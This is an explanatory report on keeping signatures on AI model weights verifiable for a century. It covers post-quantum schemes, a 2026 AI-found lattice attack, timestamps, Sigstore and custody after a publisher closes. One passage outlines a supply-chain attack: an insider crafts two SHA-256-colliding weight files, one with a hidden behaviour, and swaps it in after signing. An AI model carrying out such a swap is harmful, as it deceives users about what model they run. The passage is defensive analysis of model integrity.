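Hardware errors can reintroduce the reuse problem. If a fault corrupts one of the trees while the signer is computing it, a Winternitz key that has already signed the correct root may also sign a wrong one, and an attacker with both signatures could then forge others. NIST tells implementers to guard against attackers who deliberately cause such faults. A model publisher signs so rarely that it can compute each signature twice and release it only if the results match.

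An SLH-DSA-128s signature has 7,856 bytes, with 16 for the fresh value, 2,912 for the FORS signature, 3,920 for the seven Winternitz signatures and 1,008 for the paths through their trees. Signing takes about 2.2 million hash computations and verifying about 2,000. The standard has 12 versions, combining three levels of strength, a choice between SHA-2 and SHAKE (a relative of SHA3-256), and a choice between small signatures ("s") and fast signing ("f").

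### Which hash property has to hold?

The security of LMS, XMSS and SLH-DSA depends mainly on how hard it is to find preimages and second preimages. A second preimage is a different input with the same hash as a given one. Collisions, in which the attacker may choose both inputs, are much easier to find. Researchers published collisions for MD5 in 2004, but twenty years later finding preimages for it was still impractical. A quantum computer running Grover's search algorithm could in theory find a preimage of a 256-bit hash in about 2¹²⁸ steps instead of 2²⁵⁶, which is still far too many to carry out.

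NIST believes that collisions in SLH-DSA's internal hash functions would not weaken the scheme. A signature on a model is less robust because it covers only the manifest's hashes of the weight files. NIST warns that collisions can lead to forgeries when a signer signs a hash of the content. An attacker could prepare two weight files with the same SHA-256 value, one harmless and one with a hidden behaviour, get the publisher to sign the harmless one, and later replace it with the other. The attacker must have influenced the file before the publisher signed it, as a dishonest employee might. An outsider who attacks after the release needs a second preimage, which is a different file with the same hash as the released one.

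The manifest's hashes should also be as strong as the signature. According to NIST, SHA-256 is strong enough only for the 128-bit versions of SLH-DSA. If a publisher signs a SHA-256 manifest with SLH-DSA-256s, the hashes are weaker than the signature. Switching the manifest to SHA-512 would fix this and add 32 bytes per file.

A publisher could also cheat by creating two manifests that share one signature, releasing one, and later claiming to have signed only the other. This would take about 2¹¹⁵ hash computations with SLH-DSA-128s, while NIST's formula gives 2¹⁸⁶ for SLH-DSA-256s. Neither is feasible now, but SLH-DSA-256s has a larger safety margin for evidence that has to last a century.

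### Size and speed next to a large model

The table compares the main choices. Sizes are in bytes, and the times are rough figures for one core of an ordinary processor.

| Scheme | Public key | Signature | Speed | What must stay hard, besides breaking the manifest's hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-256 | 64 | 64 | Under a millisecond to sign or verify | Discrete logarithms on the curve |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 | Under a millisecond to sign or verify | Structured lattice problems |
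| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 | Under a millisecond to sign or verify | Structured lattice problems |
| LMS, 20 levels | 56 | about 2,800 | Fast, but creating the key takes minutes | Finding preimages and second preimages |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 | 7,856 | Tenths of a second to sign, about a millisecond to verify | Finding preimages and second preimages |
| SLH-DSA-256s | 64 | 29,792 | Tenths of a second to sign, a few milliseconds to verify | Finding preimages and second preimages |
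| SLH-DSA-256f | 64 | 49,856 | Hundredths of a second to sign, a few milliseconds to verify | Finding preimages and second preimages |

SLH-DSA signatures are more than a hundred times as large as ECDSA's. This is a serious drawback for a website that sends several signatures with every connection, but it hardly matters for model weights. Even the largest SLH-DSA signature, at 49,856 bytes, is about one four-millionth the size of a 200-gigabyte model. Signing speed doesn't matter much either. SHA-256 processes data in blocks of 64 bytes, so hashing the same model takes about three billion steps. Signing with SLH-DSA-128s adds about two million, an increase of less than 0.1%.

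A model publisher can therefore choose a scheme almost entirely for its security, which few other users of signatures can do.

### ML-DSA and the lattice assumption

ML-DSA hides its private key in a set of linear equations. The public key contains a grid of numbers, A, and a list of results, t, where

t = A·s + e.

The private key consists of s and e, which are lists of small numbers. Without e, anyone could solve for s using school algebra. With e, that method fails because the small errors grow with every step until they hide the answer. Finding s then amounts to finding a nearby point in a lattice, which is a regular grid, in more than a thousand dimensions. Cryptographers call this the learning-with-errors problem, and they know of no efficient way to solve it on ordinary or quantum computers.

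If A were completely random, the keys would be very large. ML-DSA therefore builds A from blocks of 256 by 256 numbers, and the first row of each block determines the others. The block size is called the degree, n, and the number of blocks along a side is roughly the rank, k. NIST's standards keep the degree at 256 and add security by raising the rank. ML-DSA-44 arranges the blocks four by four, and ML-DSA-87 arranges them eight by seven.

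According to *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), the best practical attacks treat these structured lattices as if they were random. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by one of its AI models, that exploits the structure.

Anthropic had shown the work two weeks earlier to members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time, leaving out smaller factors, as

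n^(poly(k) · log n),

where poly(k) is some polynomial in the rank. For a fixed rank this becomes n^(O(log n)), which grows far more slowly than the exponential cost that cryptographers had expected. If someone scaled up the standards by raising the degree, security against quantum computers would increase much less than they had thought.

The standards raise the rank instead of the degree, though, and the number of operations the attack needs rises very steeply with rank. CIRG used AI models to optimise the attack and estimate how many operations it would need against the smallest versions, including ML-DSA-44. The estimate was far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. For comparison, the observable universe contains around 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Earlier attacks on ML-DSA need vastly fewer operations and are still far out of reach.

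The formula also shows why cryptographers are still worried. With n = 256, log n is 8 (in base 2). If the exponent were just log n, the attack would take only 256⁸ = 2⁶⁴ operations. An attack taking 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations corresponds to an exponent of 125, and the actual exponent is higher still. ML-DSA's safety from this algorithm depends on the gap between 8 and the actual exponent, and nobody has proved that the gap has to exist. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in Tsai's *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026), also thinks the effect on encryption may depend strongly on whether somebody can improve the algorithm's dependence on rank. CIRG expects improvements to the attack in the near future but doesn't know whether they will make the actual standards easier to break.

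NIST assessed the results and stood by its standards, but called it "both prudent and urgent" to re-evaluate projections, given how capable AI has become at this kind of analysis. Anthropic said the algorithm had lowered its "long-term confidence" in ML-DSA and in the related encryption standard ML-KEM, according to a Reuters report that Tsai quotes. These positions are compatible. NIST has to decide what organisations should install now, and ML-DSA is clearly better than elliptic curves for that. Anthropic's doubt is more relevant to a signature that someone will check in 2090.

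Other results from 2026 also affect how far to trust lattices:

- In July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview broke two challenge keys for HAWK-256, a version of another lattice-based signature scheme, in a few hours on one server. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) adds that a separate team attacked the same scheme by a different mathematical route with GPT-5.6. HAWK rests on different assumptions from ML-DSA, and no deployed system used it.
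- In August, a researcher claimed to have a fast quantum algorithm for lattice problems in general. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) records that three other researchers soon proved that the algorithm could not work.
- CIRG mentions new attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers and take slightly less than exponential time.
- Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the theory behind them. CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence in their favour, but ML-DSA doesn't use them.

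SLH-DSA has no algebraic structure of this kind for an attacker to exploit. A future advance could still break SHA-2 or SHAKE, but that would also damage ML-DSA signatures on hashed files. SLH-DSA is therefore the safer choice for a signature that has to last for decades. As with any other scheme, a new timestamp made before a break would keep the signature valid.

### Requiring two signatures

A publisher that doesn't want to depend on one scheme can make a hybrid signature by signing the same manifest with two unrelated schemes. The verifier accepts the model only if both signatures are valid, so a forger has to break both schemes. For illustration, if ML-DSA had a 10% chance of failing over some period, SLH-DSA had a 1% chance, and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 0.1%.

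Using two signatures helps only if verifiers require both. If they accept either one, the chance of failure rises to nearly 11%. As with parallel series of timestamps, verifiers also need to know that the publisher always used both, or a forger could leave one out. They could learn this from a certificate that lists both keys.

Most proposed hybrids combine an old elliptic-curve scheme with a new post-quantum one. This is sensible during the transition, since the elliptic-curve signature still offers protection if the new scheme or its software has a flaw. It helps an archive much less, because by 2080 somebody will almost certainly have broken the elliptic-curve scheme, and the hybrid will be only as strong as its post-quantum half.

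ML-DSA-87 with SLH-DSA-256s would be a better pair for model weights, and the two signatures total 34,419 bytes. ML-DSA uses SHAKE internally, so the publisher should choose the SHA-2 version of SLH-DSA. Even then, a collision in the manifest's hash function would defeat both schemes, because they sign the same manifest.

Hybrid signatures are most useful against secret breaks, since timestamp renewal already deals with breaks that custodians hear about in time. If the company in the earlier example had signed with both an elliptic curve scheme and SLH-DSA, and verifiers knew to expect both, the attacker who secretly broke elliptic curves in 2030 could not have produced a signature that passed.

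CIRG encourages hybrids of schemes with different mathematical foundations. It also advises organisations to choose the highest security level they can support and to design systems that let them replace one scheme quickly.

### Minisign chooses hashes, Determinate chooses lattices

Frank Denis wrote Minisign, a small file-signing tool that several software projects use for their releases. He deliberately gave users no choice of algorithm, so he had to pick a single successor to Ed25519. He had planned to wait and see which new schemes NIST selected, but companies suddenly wanted post-quantum signatures after the NSA's warning of 2 December 2026. Two days later, he released a version that uses SLH-DSA.

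In *Minisign 2 is here*, Denis (2026) describes SLH-DSA as a conservative design that he expects to hold up well against both AI and quantum computers. Its public keys can be as small as Ed25519's, at 32 bytes, and its code can be short and simple, which leaves fewer ways to get it wrong. He considers it far from perfect, mainly because it is slow, but the extra time is negligible for software updates. He also writes that no known quantum algorithm breaks it more efficiently than a classical one. That is slightly too strong, because Grover's algorithm offers a quantum speedup, but the speedup makes little practical difference.

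Determinate Systems, which sells a version of Nix (a tool for building and installing software), made a different choice. It has supported ML-DSA experimentally since May 2026. In *Determinate Systems is moving to post-quantum cryptography*, Christensen (2026) announced that the company will add ML-DSA-87 signatures to the packages it already stores and phase out Ed25519.

One reason to choose ML-DSA is that the NSA approves it for national security systems. The NSA's 2022 list of approved algorithms also included LMS and XMSS for signing software and firmware but left out SLH-DSA, so a supplier to the US government has a strong reason to prefer ML-DSA. ML-DSA also saves time and storage for a service that signs a very large number of packages, because its signatures are 4,627 bytes and take less than a millisecond to make.

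A model publisher is more like Denis. It signs a few large releases a year, and people may want to check the signatures long after the software that made them is gone. It also doesn't need to use a stateful scheme to save space. Wiggers advises most applications to use SLH-DSA or ML-DSA instead of LMS or XMSS.

NIST may soon reduce SLH-DSA's main disadvantage. *Additional SLH-DSA Parameter Sets for Limited Signature Use Cases* (Moody and Dang, 2026), a draft from April, proposes six new versions with smaller signatures and faster verification, intended for software, firmware and certificates. Each key may make at most 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) signatures, a limit that a publisher signing once a minute would reach after about 32 years. The publisher would have to count the signatures from all copies of the key together but, unlike with LMS, a small miscount would not be fatal to security.

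### The schemes NIST is still judging

NIST is also running a second competition for signature schemes, as a fallback in case lattices fail. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) lists the schemes it chose in May 2026: FAEST, HAWK, MAYO, MQOM, QR-UOV, SDitH, SNOVA, SQIsign and UOV. HAWK, the only lattice-based candidate, left the competition on 29 July, the day after Anthropic disclosed its attack, according to the security firm Encryption Consulting. The third round should last about two years, according to The Quantum Insider's *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Signature Algorithms to Third Round* (2026), so final standards are unlikely before the end of the decade.

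FAEST is probably the most interesting scheme for long-term use. Its private key is a key for AES, the standard cipher, and its public key is a block of data and the encrypted version of that block. A signature proves that the signer knows the AES key without revealing it. Like SLH-DSA, FAEST therefore relies on ciphers and hash functions that people have studied for decades, but its signatures are smaller. Denis calls it "an almost perfect candidate". He decided against using it in Minisign because NIST will accept changes to the design until August 2027, and a late change would have left Minisign with a scheme that nobody else used. He would recommend it for internal systems that are easy to update. An archive should wait for the final standard, because a verifier in 2080 will need to find software for the exact version the archive used.

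Denis also considered SQIsign, which uses maps between elliptic curves, and found it promising but "too academic to commit to". UOV, MAYO, QR-UOV and SNOVA depend on the difficulty of solving systems of quadratic equations. That approach has a mixed record. In 2022, an attack broke Rainbow, a relative of UOV that had reached the final round of NIST's first competition, with a weekend of computation on a laptop. Rainbow and HAWK both reached a late round and then failed quickly, so a custodian should wait some years after a new standard appears before relying on it alone.

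### How far signing tools have got

Post-quantum signatures are less widely adopted than post-quantum encryption. According to Ryan, most web servers and browsers support the encryption scheme ML-KEM, while the signature scheme ML-DSA is only beginning to appear in software libraries and in some systems that sign software and certificates. Ivezic (2026) notes in *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* that a report by MITRE, a US research organisation, also found signatures lagging behind.

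Ryan's reason for treating encryption as more urgent than signatures doesn't apply to archives, because people will still be checking today's model signatures after quantum computers can forge them. Ryan explains that an attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them once a quantum computer exists, whereas a signature checked today is safe if nobody can forge it today.

Tools for signing model weights still rely mainly on elliptic curves. Sigstore now supports a controlled set of algorithms, which could be extended to post-quantum schemes. But the certificate authority, the log and the timestamp authority would all have to change for a whole bundle to stay secure if elliptic-curve cryptography were broken.

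A publisher doesn't have to wait for that, because Minisign 2 can sign any file, including model.sig. The publisher would store the resulting .minisig2 file beside the model and publish the 32-byte public key in several places. Ordinary model-signing software wouldn't check the extra signature, so a verifier would have to know to check it. The integrity of the weights would also still depend on the SHA-256 hashes in the manifest.

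## What can still be verified when the signers are gone?

A publisher can add a hash-based signature to its models only while it exists. After it closes, nobody can add to its statements about the files, and someone else has to keep its old signatures verifiable.

### Re-signing and re-timestamping

A company that re-signs its 2026 model in 2035, with a new key or algorithm, makes a new claim that vouches for the files as of 2035. Re-timestamping only preserves the evidence that the company signed in 2026. Any custodian who has the files and the signature can arrange it without the company's help or knowledge. BankID's *Signature Validation*, a guide from Norway's electronic identity service, describes a similar option for everyday documents. Customers can ask a timestamp authority directly for a timestamp on an already signed document, but must then embed the certificates and revocation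 data themselves.

A custodian can also sign a statement of its own about the files.

| | Re-signing | Re-timestamping | Custodian's own statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can do it | The original signer | Anyone with the files and the evidence | The custodian, in its own name |
| What it shows | The signer vouches for the files on the new date | The old signature existed before it could be forged | What the custodian says it received, checked and did |
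| After the signer closes | Impossible | Still possible | Still possible |

A publisher that re-signs its model weights should keep the old signature. If it replaces a 2026 signature with one from 2035, a verifier has only the publisher's word that these are the files it released in 2026.

### What a successor can truthfully say

If another company buys the developer in 2035, it may acquire the private signing key along with the servers. It could then produce signatures in the developer's name that pass every check. These would mislead verifiers, who would read them as statements by the people who trained and released the model. If the developer signed through Sigstore, there is no key to inherit, but whoever controls the old email address can log in and get a genuine certificate for it. A merged company that is legally the same organisation has a better claim to the old name, but it still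 can't truthfully date a new signature 2026.

The successor can instead sign a statement in its own name, for example:

- On 3 May 2035 it received 12 files from the developer, with the hashes listed.
- On the same day it checked the developer's signature, using a trust file saved in 2026, and the check passed.
- It has not changed the files since.

The first item is more convincing if the developer also signs it before closing. Such statements, one for each handover, make up the chain of custody.

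Its weakness is that a verifier has to trust every custodian in the series. Geihs's objection to notaries who vouch for old evidence and then delete it applies here too. If the successor also passes on the original signature and the evidence record, a later verifier can repeat the check in the second item instead of relying on the successor's word.

### ETSI's procedure for an expired certificate

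ETSI's draft *Procedures for Creation and Validation of AdES Digital Signatures* (2021) sets out a standard European method for deciding whether an old signature is still valid. It covers the signature formats described earlier, including XAdES and PAdES. ETSI's 2024 version keeps the same outline, and a 2025 EU regulation, available on EUR-Lex, refers to that version in its rules for officially approved validation services.

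The procedure has three possible results: passed, failed and indeterminate. An expired certificate makes the result indeterminate, because the signer may have signed before it expired. The software then looks for proofs of existence that could show the signature existed before the expiry date.

Take a company that signs a model in March 2026 under a three-year certificate, issued directly by an authority the verifier trusts. An archive makes an evidence record that month, covering the model, the signature and the certificate. On 10 June the authority issues a revocation list, a signed list of the certificates it has withdrawn. The archive downloads it and covers it with a second evidence record on 11 June. The archive renews both records on time, and in 2050 a verifier runs the procedure:

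1. The software checks the evidence records, judging each timestamp as of the date of the next one. They pass, so the software notes that the signature and certificate existed in March 2026 and the revocation list on 11 June 2026.
2. It checks the signature as of 2050. The arithmetic is correct, but the certificate expired in 2029, so the result is indeterminate.
3. It looks for the latest date on which it can still rely on the certificate. It starts at 2050 and finds only the list from 10 June 2026, which is far too old to describe 2050, so it moves the date back to 10 June 2026. The certificate wasn't on the list, and the algorithms were acceptable at that time, so the date moves no further.
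4. It asks whether the signature existed by 10 June 2026. The first evidence record proves that it did, and that this was within the certificate's lifetime. The signature passes.

If the authority had revoked the certificate in April 2028 and the archive had saved the list recording the revocation, the date in step 3 would have been April 2028. The March 2026 signature would still have passed.

A custodian should timestamp the signature first and then fetch the revocation list, before the certificate expires. If the archive had saved only a list from February and made its first timestamp in March, step 3 would have moved the date back to February, and nothing would prove that the signature existed by then. When a chain has several certificates, the software works down from the trust anchor, and each list can move the date further back. The custodian should therefore collect the lists in the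 opposite order, starting with the one for the signer's certificate and timestamping each list before fetching the one for the authority above.

The revocation list needs its own proof because a timestamp on the signature doesn't cover it. ETSI's *Disposition of Comments EN 319 102-1 V0.1.20* (2015) explains, in reply to a comment on an earlier draft, that such a timestamp covers only the signature value and so proves nothing about the certificate or its revocation status.

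The procedure normally relies on a trust anchor that the verifier still trusts today. ETSI calls the loss of a trust anchor a "very exotic case", which the software can handle by starting step 3 at the date the anchor failed. In a check a century later, lost anchors would be the normal case. The verifier would need to know when each anchor stopped being reliable, and the procedure can't determine those dates.

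### What to store, and when to collect it

Today a custodian can get, free of charge, most of what a later verifier will need, but some of it will be available for only a few years.

| Item | What it is for | When to collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates, up to the trust anchor | Linking the signer's key to a name | On release, since publishers move and delete web pages |
| Revocation lists | Showing that the certificate was good | After the first timestamp and before the certificate expires |
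| Trust anchors | Giving the check a starting point | On release, and again whenever the service changes its keys |
| Log proofs | Showing that the log contained the signature | When the publisher signs |
| Records of identities | Showing who controlled an account or address | While the publisher's documentation is online |
| Format specifications | Letting somebody write new checking software | Soon, though many other copies exist |
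| Checking software | Repeating the check | While its components can still be downloaded |
| Dates of algorithm breaks | Judging each old signature and timestamp | As the breaks become public |

Revocation lists are the most urgent records to save. ETSI notes that not all authorities provide revocation data for expired certificates, so a custodian who waits until the certificate expires may no longer be able to download the list.

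Software from 2026 will probably not run on the computers of 2126 without an emulator, so the specifications for a signature checker may be more useful than the program itself. An archive should also keep test files, including a model with a valid signature and several with different faults. Someone who rewrites the checker from the specification can then test whether it accepts the valid model and rejects the others. The archive should save later bug fixes too, since an unpatched copy of the Sigstore library that accepted expired keys would still accept them.

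### Sigstore's root keys and retired logs

A Sigstore signature has no revocation list to save, because Sigstore made its certificates valid for only ten minutes so that it would never need to revoke them. Checking the signature still requires the trust file. Petrov (2026), describing a private Sigstore installation, found this file inconvenient to distribute by hand because keys and addresses change.

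Sigstore distributes its verification keys through The Update Framework (TUF), a system in which a small root file names the keys that may approve everything else. The root keyholders regularly issue a new root file. CNCF's *Announcing the Sigstore Root Key ceremony* (2021) planned meetings every four months, with each new root chaining back to the first. Software that has an old root file downloads the later versions one by one and accepts each if enough of the previous version's keys signed it. A listing on GitHub shows root version 9, which expired on 12 September 2024, and service keys from several earlier years. Sigstore keeps distributing the old keys because software still needs them to verify old signatures.

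When Sigstore closes, the last root file will expire within months and ordinary software will reject it. Sigstore's *Threat Model* presents the requirement for fresh files as a protection, since it stops an attacker from serving outdated keys. The same requirement is an obstacle for an archive, so the verifier will have to give the stored trust file to the software directly.

A trust file saved on the day of signing won't include key thefts that Sigstore discovers later. If somebody steals a service's key, Sigstore can mark the key as compromised from a certain date, so that earlier signatures still pass. The custodian should therefore save a second copy of the file a few years later, and keep the last one issued before any algorithm break, with a timestamp on each. These copies don't help if an attacker gains control of the root keys, because Sigstore's administrators could not then recover.

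The logs close much sooner than the root. Under the plan in Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, Sigstore gives each new log its own address, freezes it soon after opening the next one, and eventually shuts it down. The new logs don't support looking up an entry by its hash, which is another reason to store the log's proof with the model. Sigstore also split the older service's log into parts so that it could change signing keys, according to Red Hat's *Sharding for Security and Scalability* (2022), so a verifier must check an old entry against the key for the part that contains it.

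Sigstore has since changed its plan and will keep the first version as the default for the foreseeable future, because the move to post-quantum algorithms will disrupt users anyway and it doesn't want to disrupt them twice. A model archive would choose a different default, because the first version's dates could no longer be trusted if P-256 were broken. A publisher that expects its signatures to matter for decades can opt into the second version, which is already running.

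### Names that pass to someone else

A Sigstore certificate names an account, such as an email address or a code repository, and accounts change hands. Anyone who buys an expired domain can receive its email and use it to reset passwords and take over accounts. PyPI's *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025) reports that the Python package index stopped treating more than 1,800 email addresses as verified in about ten weeks because their domains were expiring. Repository names have the same problem. GitHub's *Repo-jacking explained* (2024) describes the risk when a user changes a username and leaves the old one free for someone else to register.

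If a stranger later takes over the signer's email address, that doesn't invalidate an old signature with a reliable date. Sigstore certifies that the signer logged in to that account at a particular time, so a stranger who takes over the address in 2050 can't get a certificate dated 2026. The stranger can, however, get a genuine certificate dated 2050, sign altered weights with it and call them a corrected release. A verifier who checks only the name will accept them. The stored record therefore has to include the address and the dates between which it belonged to the company.

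Permanent ID numbers help distinguish a repository from a later one that reuses its name. For new repositories, GitHub now includes the owner's and the repository's numbers in the token that proves the repository's identity (GitHub, 2026). PyPI's *Internals and Technical Details* describes a similar check on the owner's number. Nesbitt recounts that npm, the JavaScript registry, tied publishing rights to a repository's name until someone reported the security problem. Email addresses, such as the one under which IBM signs its Granite models, have no such number.

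### Destroying the signing key

Destroying a private key prevents anyone from stealing it later and casting doubt on old signatures. Sigstore's signers destroy their keys within minutes. A company with a long-lived key can destroy it when the business closes, so that whoever buys its assets can't sign in its name. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* explains that the signer doesn't need to keep the private key because the certificate permanently ties the matching public key to the signer's identity.

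Destroying the private key doesn't prevent forgery once the signature algorithm is broken, because an attacker can then compute the private key from the public key. No one can prove that every copy of the key was destroyed, either.

A complete list of genuine signatures would expose many forgeries. In *Dual-sign checkpoint with PQC signing algorithm*, the Sigstore developer Hayden-IO argues that an attacker who recovers a throwaway key would have to enter any new signature in Sigstore's log, where others could discover it. He proposes that the log sign its checkpoints (summaries of its contents) with ML-DSA as well as Ed25519, so that an attacker who breaks elliptic curves can't also forge the log. However, Sigstore (2025) says its public service will wait for reliable, vetted post-quantum implementations.

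A company that uses its own key can do something similar when it closes. It would publish a list of everything it signed with that key, get timestamps on the list and then destroy the key. If a release supposedly from 2026 turned up in 2060 and wasn't on the list, a verifier would have good reason to reject it.

### Promises to keep the weights

All this evidence is useless without the weight files. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use from then on, "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, dates the announcement to 4 November. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the company's full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude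 Opus 3*. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, wrote at the time that the steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs. Developers who release their weights openly need such a promise less, because many people hold copies, although none of them is obliged to keep one.

Anthropic's stated minimum lasts only as long as the company does, and custody becomes difficult after that. If another company takes it over, the new owner may continue the policy or drop it. In a bankruptcy, the weights are an asset, and whoever winds up the company has to raise money for its creditors. Someone would buy the newest models. A model retired ten years earlier might be worth less than its storage costs, and a public pledge probably wouldn't bind a buyer to keep the files. If the files are encrypted, losing the decryption key would have the same effect as deleting them.

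A developer that still exists could reduce this risk by depositing encrypted copies with an outside institution, along with rules for releasing the key. It could also publish a timestamped hash of each retired model's manifest. The hash reveals practically nothing about the weights, but a later custodian who obtained the files could use it to show that they are the right ones.

### When an authority closes

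Certificate and timestamp authorities go out of business too. ETSI's policy for timestamp authorities (2016) has a clause on termination plans, but an authority that fails suddenly may not close in an orderly way.

In July 2011 an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, to issue more than 500 fraudulent certificates, including one for Google that somebody used to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. When this became public, browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, the Dutch government took control of its operations, and a court declared it bankrupt that September. The security firm Fox-IT, which investigated for the government, found serial numbers on the company's servers that matched no certificate in its official records. The intruder also had access to servers that held the logs. Investigators were able to study the surviving records, but nobody could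 use them to compile a complete list of what DigiNotar's keys had signed.

Someone holding a document signed under a DigiNotar certificate in 2009 had to rely on evidence collected before DigiNotar failed, such as the certificate, a revocation list and a timestamp from a different authority. A custodian who plans to request an authority's records later is assuming that, if the authority fails, it will do so in an orderly way that leaves those records available.

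### A verifier in 2126

Suppose a verifier in 2126 has a model that a company signed through Sigstore in 2026, using the second version of the log. The company, Sigstore and the first timestamp authority closed long ago, and attackers can break every algorithm in model.sig. The check would go as follows:

1. The verifier checks the newest archive timestamp with a public key that people still trust in 2126.
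2. The verifier works back through the renewals to 2026, using the stored certificates and a history of when each algorithm failed. This shows that the weights, model.sig and the trust file all existed in 2026.
3. The verifier compares the trust file with copies from other archives. The evidence record shows only that the file is old, and a forger could have made a false one in 2026.
4. The verifier checks the certificate against the trust file, and checks that the timestamp in model.sig falls within the certificate's ten minutes.
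5. The verifier checks the signature on the manifest and compares every file with its hash.
6. The verifier looks up which organisation controlled the named account in 2026.

Losing one item has very different effects depending on which it is:

| Missing item | What the verifier can still show |
|---|---|
| One model file | The other files match the signed manifest |
| model.sig | The files existed in 2026, but not who signed them |
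| Signing timestamp inside model.sig | Somebody with the throwaway key signed before the archive's first timestamp |
| Trust file | Some authority named this account, but not that it was Sigstore |
| Record of identities | The account that signed, but not who controlled it |
| Checking software | Everything, once somebody has rewritten it from the specifications |
| A renewal made in time | Nothing about 2026 from this record |

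In the third case, the signature is still some evidence, although ordinary software would reject it because nothing proves that the signer acted within the ten minutes. If the archive stored the model two days after its release, a thief would have had only those two days to steal a key that the signer should already have thrown away.

Several of the other missing items can be found elsewhere. All Sigstore signatures from the same period use the same trust file, so thousands of people may have a copy, and libraries will have the specifications. The model's own signature and evidence record are much rarer and may exist only where the model does. Only a missed renewal can't be repaired afterwards, unless another custodian kept a separate series for the same files.

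## Can a date be proved without trusting an authority?

Every check so far assumes that the first timestamp authority gave the right time. If the authority lied, or somebody stole its key, every later renewal preserves the false date.

### Linking each timestamp to earlier ones

Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, looked for a way to prevent false dates even when the service and its customer conspire. Their main solution makes each timestamp depend on earlier requests, which nobody can predict:

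1. A client sends the service a hash, which becomes, say, request 5,001.
2. The service signs a certificate with the request's number, time, client and hash. It also includes the time, client and hash of request 5,000, and a hash that depends in the same way on all the requests before that.
3. When request 5,002 arrives, the service tells the first client who sent it.

Anyone who doubts certificate 5,001 can ask the next client for certificate 5,002, which must contain the hash from request 5,001, and can check later certificates the same way. To backdate a file, the service would have to insert its hash into certificates that other people already hold. It can't issue a certificate for a future date either, because it doesn't yet have the requests that will come just before it. Haber and Stornetta note that none of this depends on signatures.

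The service could still use imaginary clients to invent a whole chain "long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger". Clients must also keep their certificates, and few would still have them after fifty years. Publishing a hash that depends on every request so far solves both problems, as long as nobody can withdraw it later. Bayer and colleagues suggested publishing it in newspaper advertisements, which libraries keep on microfilm.

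### From one manifest to a published root

Today's methods publish the root of a hash tree and give each user an inclusion proof, a short list of hashes that connects one entry to the root. Suppose a model's manifest is one of 2³⁰ entries in a log, just over a billion. The log combines hashes in pairs, so it reaches the root after 30 rounds.

Let v₀ be the hash of the manifest, H the hash function, and s₁ to s₃₀ the neighbouring hashes in the proof. The verifier calculates:

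| Round | Position of the verifier's hash | Position of its neighbour | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600,000,002 | 600,000,003 | v₁ = H(v₀, s₁) |
| 2 | 300,000,001 | 300,000,000 | v₂ = H(s₂, v₁) |
| 3 | 150,000,000 | 150,000,001 | v₃ = H(v₂, s₃) |
| … | … | … | … |
| 30 | 1 | 0 | v₃₀ = H(s₃₀, v₂₉) |

A hash in an even position goes on the left of its pair, and one in an odd position goes on the right. Halving the position and rounding down gives the position in the next round. A log keeps its entries in order, so it doesn't sort each pair as RFC 4998 does.

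If v₃₀ equals the published root, the manifest existed before the root was public. The 30 hashes take 960 bytes, and a log twice as large would need only one more hash. A forger would need a second preimage for one of the hashes along the path to fit an altered manifest to the same root.

### A hash in the newspaper

In 1995 Surety, the company that Haber and Stornetta started, began printing a hash every week in a classified advertisement in the Sunday *New York Times*. Surety's *Our Technology* explains that each printed hash depends on every file hash the company has processed by then. A customer can hash a file, follow the stored path to that week's hash and compare the result with a copy of the newspaper, without contacting Surety.

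The number printed in the newspaper proves that the file existed before that Sunday. Surety also records a more exact time, but it could rearrange the current week's requests until the page goes to press, unless other customers' records contradicted it. For anything older, the verifier doesn't have to trust Surety, only that the newspaper printed the number it received and that libraries kept their copies.

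It is unclear whether the advertisement still runs. Surety's website describes it in the present tense, but the page has no date. Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020) includes 2018 photographs of Haber with the printed hash. He displayed the advertisement again in October 2019, according to NYSSCPA's *Inventors of Blockchain Explain Project's Humble Beginnings, Sound Warnings About Its Future*. An archive that wants to use the service can check a Sunday paper first. The hashes already in print are just as useful even if the advertisement has stopped.

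### Guardtime's keyless infrastructure

Guardtime, an Estonian company, gives much more precise dates. Its keyless signing infrastructure (KSI) combines all the requests from each second into a hash tree and adds the root to a second, permanent hash tree called the "calendar". The left and right turns on the path through the calendar show which second an entry belongs to. Guardtime's *KSI Service Disclosure Statement* (2025) says the times are accurate to within one second.

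Guardtime publishes a code from the calendar every month and has it printed in a newspaper. A new timestamp depends on an ordinary signature until the next code is published, so it is not yet "keyless". After publication, the customer can "extend" the timestamp, which replaces the signature with hashes that link the timestamp to the published code. Guardtime recommends doing this before archiving.

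Even then, the software normally gets the code from a file that Guardtime signs every month. Guardtime (2023) calls checking without this file a "next level safety net". A verifier in 2126 would probably have to check without the file, by comparing the code with the one printed in an old newspaper.

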